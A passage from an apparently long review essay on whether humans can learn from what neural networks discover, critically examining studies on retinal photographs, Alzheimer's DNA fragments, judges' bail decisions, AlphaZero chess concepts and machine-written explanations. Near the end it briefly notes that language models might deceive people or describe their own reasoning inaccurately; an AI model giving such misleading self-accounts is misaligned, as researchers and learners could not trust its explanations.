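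Some of the five are also weaker than others. The p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the team had predicted the directions, but with two-sided tests only the p-values for the branches, the branching points and the dark ring would stay below 0.05. The results for the first 100 photographs also contain ten p-values below 0.05, not nine, and the team never retested vessel coverage around the fovea. If it had and found nothing, correcting for ten hypotheses would have left the same three. The 500 photographs also seem to come from 367 patients, and the tests treat two eyes of one person as separate cases, which tends to make p-values too small.

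Four of the five differences that held up describe much the same thing, that men have more visible vessels, so the five are not all separate discoveries. The idea that men have a more prominent optic disc mostly failed. The disc was neither significantly brighter nor sharper in men even in the first sample, and the difference in its area disappeared in the second. Only the darker ring around it held up. Delavari and colleagues treated the altered photographs as a source of guesses, so they could use measurements to correct their interpretation of the pictures.

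### Teaching the differences to ophthalmologists

The team then tried to teach the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. In each of 100 trials, participants saw one male and one female retina side by side and had to pick the male one. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither significantly better than guessing. Everyone then spent about 15 minutes on a presentation of the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. In another 100 trials without feedback, the ophthalmologists were right 65.9% of the time and the others 66.2%.

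For the ophthalmologists, the effect size is very large (d = 2.63) because they differed little from one another. Their accuracy rose by only 14 percentage points. Still, people could do something without the network that no ophthalmologist had been trained to do.

It is less clear how much of this they owe to the explanation. The study had no group that practised with feedback but without hearing about the differences, and people can learn a good deal from 50 corrected examples. The sizes of the measured differences are another reason for doubt. With an effect of 0.27, a person who counted vessel branches perfectly and used nothing else would pick the male retina only about 58% of the time. The participants did better, so they must have combined several differences or picked up others during practice.

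Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything the network had learned, because they did about as well as it did. The scores can be compared because AUROC is also the chance that the network ranks a male retina above a female one. But people can reach the same score with different cues, and their 66% is clearly below the network's 0.73 on the Vancouver photographs and much further below the larger network's 0.93. The larger network probably used something else as well, since Korot and colleagues found it was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of eyes with a diseased one. This suggests that it used the fovea, though diseased eyes may differ in other ways. The one measure of the fovea that Delavari's team retested showed no difference.

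All the photographs in the two tests came from a hospital that also supplied some of the training data, so the five differences still need testing in another population. They may also be less new than they seem, because earlier researchers had compared about 40 measures of men's and women's retinas and reported differences in the vessels and the area around the disc. Delavari's team rightly objects that those researchers didn't correct for the number of measures, since two out of 40 would pass by luck. But the new results partly confirm the old ones, making some of them more believable.

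### Alzheimer's disease and DNA fragments

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an attempt to learn from a model that uses these fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's partner Prima Mente built the model, Pleiades, which has 7 billion parameters. Its training data included DNA sequences and methylation, chemical marks that affect which genes are active. Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades with blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

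Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to depend mainly on that. Probes could detect both methylation and fragment length in the activations, but this didn't show which the classifier used. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and used attribution to rank its features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Cancer researchers already study fragment lengths, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's.

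Goodfire found further support in how Pleiades arranges the fragments. The activations for fragments of different lengths lie along a curve, and Goodfire singled out the point at 167 base pairs, the length of the DNA wrapped around one protein spool in the cell plus a short linking piece. This is weak evidence, because Goodfire writes in one passage that the curve bends least at 167 and in another that it bends most there, and either result could be given a biological explanation.

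The next step was much more useful. Goodfire calculated seven summaries of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measures. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from the training group and kept the 11 measures their procedure selected in at least 90 samples. They used these in a logistic regression, which anyone can calculate without Pleiades.

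The bootstrap doesn't replace a correction for testing 2,478 hypotheses. If none of the measures had anything to do with the disease, about 124 would still have a p-value below 0.05. A measure that separates the 81 people by luck will also separate most of the bootstrap samples, because they are drawn from the same people. The real test was on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, who differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. For comparison, Goodfire applied the same selection procedure to methylation and to estimates of which cells the DNA came from.

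| Measures in the simple model | AUROC on 25 new people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cells of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length "generalizes better" than the older measures. It did in these 25 people, but they are too few to show much about anyone else. If 12 of them had the disease, moving one of those 12 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08. The interval for methylation includes 0.78, so methylation might be just as good.

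Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equal, so it is better to look at the difference between them, which is 0.23. The widths of the intervals imply standard errors of about 0.10 for fragment length and 0.13 for methylation. If the errors of the two models are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.16

and its 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.55, which includes zero. The true interval could be narrower, because Goodfire tested both models on the same people and their errors may be related. Goodfire could find out by resampling the 25 people and comparing the two models each time, but reports only the separate intervals. For now the results support a weaker claim, that fragment length carries some information about Alzheimer's disease in both cohorts. The claim that the other measures add to it is weaker still, since 0.78 and 0.84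 are very close for a sample this small.

Goodfire also tested the final classifier on people with and without Parkinson's disease. Its AUROC was 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier could help tell the two diseases apart. But the classifier would also fail on the Parkinson's data if it depended on how the Alzheimer's studies had handled their samples. A more informative test would include Alzheimer's patients whose samples were processed in the same laboratory as the Parkinson's samples. If the classifier identified those patients and still failed on Parkinson's, sample handling would be a much less likely explanation.

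Goodfire acknowledges most of these limitations. It calls the work an early proof of concept, notes the small samples and wide intervals, and says interpretability can't show whether fragment length reflects the disease or an artefact of data collection. It also says validation in larger cohorts is underway. Its most modest claim, that explanations can help researchers choose which hypotheses to test first, is also the most convincing. Without the explanation, Goodfire would have started with methylation.

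### Defendants' faces and judges' decisions

Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, this should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used a neural network to look for unknown influences on the decision. The study is about how judges behave, and it does not claim that faces show who is a criminal.

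They trained the network on 22,696 cases from one county in North Carolina to predict from the police photograph alone whether the judge had jailed the defendant. Its AUROC was 0.625, compared with 0.78 for a model that also used the charge, the criminal record, age and sex. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the photograph alone provided (0.625 − 0.5)/(0.78 − 0.5), or about 45%, of the predictive signal. Measured by R², its share was about 27%. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the network's highest scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

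To check whether the network had only rediscovered known biases, the researchers collected ratings of skin tone and of four traits that psychologists already knew to matter, such as how trustworthy a face looks. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, to capture anything that people can sense but not put into words. Together with age, sex and race, these measures explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. Controlling for them reduced the network's coefficient for predicting the judges' decisions only from 0.70 to 0.62.

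It was harder to find out what the network had learned. If 20 yes-or-no traits were each assigned by coin flip, two people would differ in ten of them on average, so comparing real photographs suggests far too many hypotheses. The researchers therefore used a second model to generate pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible except in the network's predicted chance that the person would go to jail.

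The researchers had volunteers interpret these pairs rather than doing it themselves, because they worried that people might project ideas onto the faces as they do onto inkblots. The volunteers guessed which face in each pair had the higher score and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. When they then described the difference in words, many said that some faces looked well-groomed and others untidy. The researchers then made new pairs in which both faces were equally well-groomed, and people consistently named a second difference, which the researchers call "heavy-faced", meaning a wider, rounder or puffier face.

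Other people rated real police photographs for these two features without using the network. Judges jailed the most well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the least well-groomed quarter. For heavy faces the difference was 7 points. Both features still predicted the decisions after the researchers controlled for demographics and the known psychological traits. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either feature. So people used the network to find two regularities that they could name, measure and check without it. But the procedure can't go much beyond existing concepts, because somebody has to be able to name the difference.

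The researchers were also unusually careful with their data. They put all of a person's arrests in the same part of the dataset, reported their main results on 9,604 cases that they had not used for training, and left another 19,009 cases untouched until the journal had accepted the paper. They had run many models while writing it, so they could have chosen results that looked good on the 9,604 cases by luck. The main findings were similar in the untouched cases, some of which came from a later six months, but all of the cases came from the same county.

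Judges might use a face as a sign of real risk. The researchers could not test this directly, because jailed defendants cannot be rearrested while in jail, so they calculated what it would require. A one-unit rise in the network's prediction went with a rise of 0.696 in the rate of jailing, and a one-unit rise in the predicted risk of a new arrest went with a rise of 0.610. If the face mattered only as a sign of risk, a one-unit rise in the network's prediction would have to go with a rise of 0.696/0.610 = 1.14 in actual new arrests. Among released defendants, the rise was 0.61. For the average to reach 1.14, the rise among jailed defendants would have to be 2.88, nearly five times the figure for released defendants. The researchers tentatively conclude that judges are making errors.

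In an experiment, people with no connection to the cases acted as judges. They saw a criminal record and a photograph of a face that the researchers had randomly altered to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy. They were more likely to choose jail for people whose faces looked less well-groomed or less heavy. Differences in the records can't explain this, since the researchers paired photographs with records at random. But the participants weren't judges, and altering a face to look well-groomed may also change something else about it. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing what causes real judges' decisions is beyond the scope of their study.

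### How far each study got

| Test | Retinas | Alzheimer's disease | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the hypothesis first | Yes, 14 with directions | Partly: length as a topic, exact measures chosen from training data | Yes, features named before people rated them |
| Measure without the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Untouched data | Yes, 100 and then 400 photographs | Yes, 25 people | Yes, 19,009 cases |
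| Independent population | Not attempted | Passed, but with 25 people | Not attempted |
| Existing predictors | Not attempted | Attempted, inconclusive | Passed |
| Condition where it should fail | Not attempted for the lesson | Passed, but open to another reading | None among the main results |
| Intervention | Not attempted | Not attempted | Passed with people who were not judges |

Counting how many tests each study passed would be misleading, because the same test can be strong in one study and weak in another. Only the Alzheimer's study used an independent population, but its 25 people are much weaker evidence than the judges study's 19,009 untouched cases, even though those all came from a single county. The judges study has the strongest evidence overall, partly because its subject is easier to test. Arrest records are plentiful, and researchers can alter a photograph in seconds, but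 they can't easily alter the length of the DNA fragments in a patient's blood.

All three studies replaced the network with measurements that other people can repeat, so researchers could test each finding on new data without more interpretability work. The retinal differences could be tested first, because large collections of photographs from other hospitals already exist. For the DNA fragments, a larger study should record how long each tube stood before analysis and compare patients and volunteers whose tubes were handled alike. For the judges, the most informative cases would be those decided without seeing the defendant. Grooming should not affect those decisions, so if it still predicted who went to jail, it would have to be correlated with something else in the case that did.

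## Whether people learn from the explanations

The ophthalmologists who were taught to tell men's retinas from women's did improve, but this may have been due to practice rather than the explanation. Most studies of explanations show even less about learning, because they test people while the AI is still helping them. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people. The most common measure was how well people made decisions while seeing the model's prediction and explanation. Someone can do well on such a test by copying the prediction, without learning anything.

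A person has learned from an explanation if she later does better on new cases, working without the AI, than she would have if she hadn't seen the explanation.

### How to test for learning

Suppose a network detects a disease from tissue slides, and an explanation of the network points to a pattern that pathologists have never used. To find out whether the explanation can teach them the pattern, researchers could first have the pathologists diagnose some slides unaided, to see what they can already do and whether they have room to improve.

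The researchers then randomly divide the pathologists into two groups. One studies a set of slides with the correct diagnoses and the explanation. The other studies the same slides and diagnoses for the same length of time, but without the explanation. Without the second group, the researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or from practice, seeing the right answers, or getting used to the test.

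Everyone then diagnoses new slides, since people might remember the old ones. The new slides could be easier, so half of each group should get set A before the teaching and set B after it, and the other half the reverse. Some slides should come from other hospitals, to show whether people can use the pattern in unfamiliar conditions. The correct diagnoses should come from something like a biopsy, because people would get credit for repeating the network's mistakes if the diagnoses came from the network.

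Everyone takes another test a few weeks later, because people can often apply a rule they read ten minutes ago but forget it within a month.

If the group with the explanation goes from 55% to 75% correct, and the other group from 55% to 70%, the explanation added 5 points, not 20. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation in much the same way:

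effect = average score with the explanation − average score with the examples alone

The effect can be negative, in which case people would have been better off without the explanation.

### AlphaZero's concepts and four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that human games lack, then tested whether they could teach these concepts to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles.

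AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search uses the network to explore many lines of play, meaning sequences of moves and replies, and settles on one. In the journal version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, reason that if a concept motivates a plan, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along a rejected one. They therefore looked for a concept vector **v** that solves this problem:

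minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

**z**ₜ⁺ denotes the network's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and **z**ₜ⁻ denotes its activations after t moves of the rejected line. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in **v**. Keeping it small forces most entries to zero, which is meant to remove irrelevant information. A vector of zeros would meet the condition as written, so in practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin.

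Suppose there are only three activations and the margin is 1. On the first move, subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gives 2, 1 and −1. On the next move, it gives 2, −1 and 1. Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line both times, and the solution is **v** = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the other two zero weight.

If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them might be arbitrary. They also compared each chosen line with several rejected lines that branched off at different moves, which makes **v** less likely to mix several concepts.

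To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers used positions where two versions of it disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. The researchers searched two layers of the network where activations varied more across AlphaZero's games than across grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, though not that it is useful.

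Many of the vectors found this way apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them by trying to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. When they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead, it improved much less. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

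The next filter was for novelty. The researchers found the main directions in which the activations vary, once for human games (**u**ᵢʰ) and once for AlphaZero's games (**u**ᵢᵃ). They then measured how well the first k directions of each kind could rebuild the concept vector:

novelty = min ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ **u**ᵢʰ‖² − min ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ **u**ᵢᵃ‖²

Each minimum is the error that remains after choosing the best weights β or γ. A concept passed only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k tested. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both. The novelty test is probably lenient, because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games. It also compares games, so an idea may pass even if players know it but rarely get to use it.

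Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept, then went back over those puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
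| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The last grandmaster's second score may be a misprint, since the reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made a natural bishop move. AlphaZero moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could give up the queen, usually valued at 9 points, for a bishop and a knight worth 6 together, and still come out ahead. White would be losing after the same trade if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two after it.

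### What the grandmasters' scores can show

All four grandmasters improved, but there was no comparison group. Schut and colleagues point out that the teaching may have led the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, without learning any particular concept. They think grandmasters are less prone to this than weaker players, but they can't say how much it mattered. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random difficult positions, like the comparison used for the student programs, would have helped to settle this.

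This missing group matters especially here because the grandmasters never saw the concept vectors. They saw AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen using the vectors. The study therefore gives some evidence that very strong players can learn from AlphaZero's moves, but little evidence that finding the concepts first helped them learn.

The tests before and after the teaching used different puzzles. The researchers assigned puzzles to the tests at random, so neither was systematically easier, but with only 12 puzzles in each, one may well have been easier by chance.

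The reported standard error also looks too small. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but a total gain of 11 puzzles distributed this way implies a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. This calculation also treats the 13 concepts as independent, although the results come from only four people.

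An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, so its move is usually good, but another move may be just as good. Checking the grandmasters' answers with a different chess program would show whether they were choosing better moves or only moves more like AlphaZero's.

It is also hard to say what the chess players learned. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept in the bishop puzzle involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but they admit that it isn't immediately clear what the concept's puzzles have in common. Although a chess player can use an idea she can't put into words, a scientist usually needs to state a lesson before she can test it on new data, as the researchers who studied retinas and judges did.

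Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed to draw statistical conclusions.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from machines for much longer. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and within a few years anyone could download programs at least as strong. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. The players' moves became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these became more closely associated with good play.

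This evidence is stronger than the grandmaster study in two ways: it covers a great many games, and the improvement shows up in play over several years rather than in a single test after the teaching. But no comparable group of professionals went without the programs, so other changes in how people train might account for some of the improvement. Players may also have memorised openings the programs often play. As in the grandmaster study, a machine rated the moves, and people who copy machines will tend to score well.

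In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, credits the improvement to "the creative moves taken by superhuman AI". Shin and colleagues write, more cautiously, that the programs may have prompted players to explore. Either way, players could see the programs' moves and evaluations and try their own alternatives, but they had no explanation of what the networks had learned. If experts can learn this much from a model's answers alone, an explanation has to teach them more than the answers would.

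### Rules that help and rules that harm

Comparison groups are easier to set up with volunteers and simple problems. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard he called ultra-strong machine learning. To meet it, a program must improve its own performance and also teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the examples alone. Researchers have mostly tested this with inductive logic programming, which learns readable rules from examples. Because the rules are the model itself, and are easy to check in a game, these experiments isolate the last step, which is whether people learn from the explanation.

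Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues first demonstrated that people can learn from a program's explanation in *Ultra-strong machine learning* (2018). Their task involved a relational concept, which, like "grandparent", depends on how things are connected. Participants couldn't work out the concept from examples, but they could apply the program's definition correctly.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues looked for both harm and benefit from explanations. They first tested noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect in three groups of people. Many of the adults already played well, and the explanations seem to have overwhelmed the schoolchildren. The researchers then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players win by taking a whole island or three copies of one resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses.

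Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine others, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone saw which of two moves was right. Half also saw an explanation in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online whose initial scores were near the average, 29 with explanations and 29 without.

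The explanations made no clear difference in positions that could be won in one move. They helped in positions that took two moves (p = 0.028), where the rule is short. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty, and the rule is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent none. Your opponent can then block only one of your pairs. In positions that took three moves, people did worse after reading the explanation (p = 0.005). The rule for those positions is to make a pair that your opponent has to block, in a way that lets you make two pairs on your next turn.

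The rule for winning in three moves was true, and the explanation presented it correctly. Ai and colleagues think it did harm because people took in only part of it. They propose that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window". The rule has to be simple enough to learn, and applying it has to take less effort than working out the answer without it. They measure simplicity by how many possible sets of rules a learner would have to choose from:

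number of possibilities = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of rules in the set, m the number of templates a rule can follow, p the number of basic ideas it can use, and j the maximum number of conditions it can have. The Island Game has m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and the seven needed to win in three moves give about 34 billion.

The window is plausible, but this experiment is a weak test of it. The researchers estimated how many rules people could handle from the same participants' written descriptions of their strategies, so the limit was partly fitted to the results it is meant to explain. Correcting for tests on three kinds of position also weakens the evidence of a benefit, which remains statistically significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg method but not under the stricter Bonferroni correction. The evidence of harm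 remains significant under both. A second group, of seven students who had explanations and two who didn't, was too small to help.

One response is to teach a complicated rule in stages. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that people benefited from a curriculum that introduced gradually more complex concepts. Such a curriculum might have helped with the three-move rule, since that rule contains the two-move rule.

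### Explanations written by language models

People wrote or adapted the explanations in those experiments, which takes an expert's time for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models write the explanations. A logic program learned how to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible, and the language models turned its rules into plain English.

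The best test splits the possible faults most evenly. If any of eight parts could be faulty, a test that leaves four possibilities whatever the result provides one bit of information. A test of a single part provides only 0.54 bits on average, because it usually leaves seven possibilities. The researchers scored each participant's choice of test by how much information it would provide compared with the best available test.

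The study divided 144 people into groups that learned from the examples alone, from the examples with the language models' explanations, or from the examples with short explanations by experts. Everyone then took tests on circuits and on two related problems: finding a clog in a system of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The explanations made no significant difference to the scores on any of the three problems.

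Among the 56 people who had started well, those given the experts' explanations did much better on the circuits than those given the language models' explanations or none. This is only something to test in a future experiment, because the researchers looked at several subgroups after the planned analysis had found nothing.

Three language models, two of which had also written explanations for the study, had rated the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, depth and detail. They gave higher ratings to the machine-written explanations than to the hand-made templates that had helped people in earlier studies. A high rating therefore doesn't show that an explanation will teach anyone. The experts' explanations were brief and focused on the rule for choosing a test, whereas the language models' were longer and more elaborate.

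### Learning while taking advice

Outside experiments, people mostly see explanations alongside a recommendation while they are trying to get something done. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn anything in this situation. Participants made nutrition decisions with advice that they were told came from an AI, though the researchers had prepared it.

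When participants saw a recommendation with an explanation before deciding, they made better decisions than people without help, but they did not learn. The same happened when they first decided for themselves, then saw the advice and could change their minds. In another experiment, participants saw the explanation without the recommendation and had to work out what it implied. They made better decisions and also learned.

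Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people learned in the last case because they had to think about the explanation. A recommendation lets people skip that thinking. If they are right, a scientist who wants to learn from a model should try to predict its output from the explanation before looking at the output. The experiments show when people pay attention to an explanation, but because the advice concerned established facts about food, they don't show whether people can learn something that nobody knew.

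### What the learner already knows

Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that an explanation alone can help people understand a model's answers, but not what the true answers are or where the model goes wrong. For that, people need relevant knowledge of their own. The paper assumes that the model has already made the best prediction it can, so an explanation computed from the model contains nothing further that could reveal its mistakes.

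Suppose a model classifies a prostate scan as cancerous, and the explanation highlights a dark patch. A doctor who knows where the prostate is may see that the patch lies outside it and reject the answer, but someone without that knowledge has no reason to disagree.

The conclusion about f seems too strong when the AI is absent. If a model is right 90% of the time and its explanation gives a complete rule that anyone can apply, a person who knew nothing about the subject could learn the rule and also be right 90% of the time. She would have learned something about the world, or at least about cases like those in the data. But Chen and colleagues are right that she couldn't tell which 10% of her answers were wrong, because she would have learned the model's mistakes along with what it gets right.

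Chen and colleagues found in experiments that people agreed with the model more often when they couldn't use their own knowledge of the task, and when the explanation fitted what they already believed. They note that these results support their theory but don't directly test its main claims. The second result is a problem for anyone hoping to learn something new, because people may reject a true lesson that surprises them.

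Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly because of what they already knew about chess. They borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best what they can't yet do alone but can do with help. A concept just beyond a world champion's understanding may be far too advanced for a beginner.

### Teaching through dialogue

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose that language models adapt their explanations to each person, as a good teacher does. The model would talk with someone, work out what they understand, and use that to decide what to explain next. The researchers contrast this approach with methods that inspect a model's internals, and hope the approach could help people learn concepts that only the model has.

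They accept that a conversation may give a less complete account than inspection, and that it suits cooperative models better than ones that might deceive people. Even a cooperative model can be mistaken about itself, because its description of how it reaches an answer is another output, which may be convincing without matching what the network computes. This matters less if the lesson is about the world and researchers can test it without the model, but a learner who is persuaded may see no need to test it.

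The proposal is still mostly a research programme. An experiment in Turkish high schools shows why people who learn by talking with an AI should be tested without it. Bastani and colleagues let some students use GPT-4 while practising mathematics (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Students with an ordinary chat interface did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose version was designed to give hints instead of answers did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4, but more accurate answers would not stop students from relying on them. The study tested how well a chatbot can teach ordinary school mathematics, not whether people can learn discoveries from it.

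Kim and colleagues say that teaching through conversation with a model is hard to evaluate, because the learner's replies change the model's later responses. No two people get the same explanation, so researchers can't judge the teaching by studying one text. They can still randomly assign people to a conversation or a fixed explanation of the same material, give both groups the same time and the same answers, and test them alone on new cases.

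Players may not need explanations in words. Schut and colleagues suggest letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to find out from its replies why it didn't choose their plans. A larger study could compare three groups: players who explore concept puzzles this way, players who only see AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and players who see its solutions to random positions. There are enough strong amateurs to fill all three groups, and they could take part as long as the concepts were new to them.
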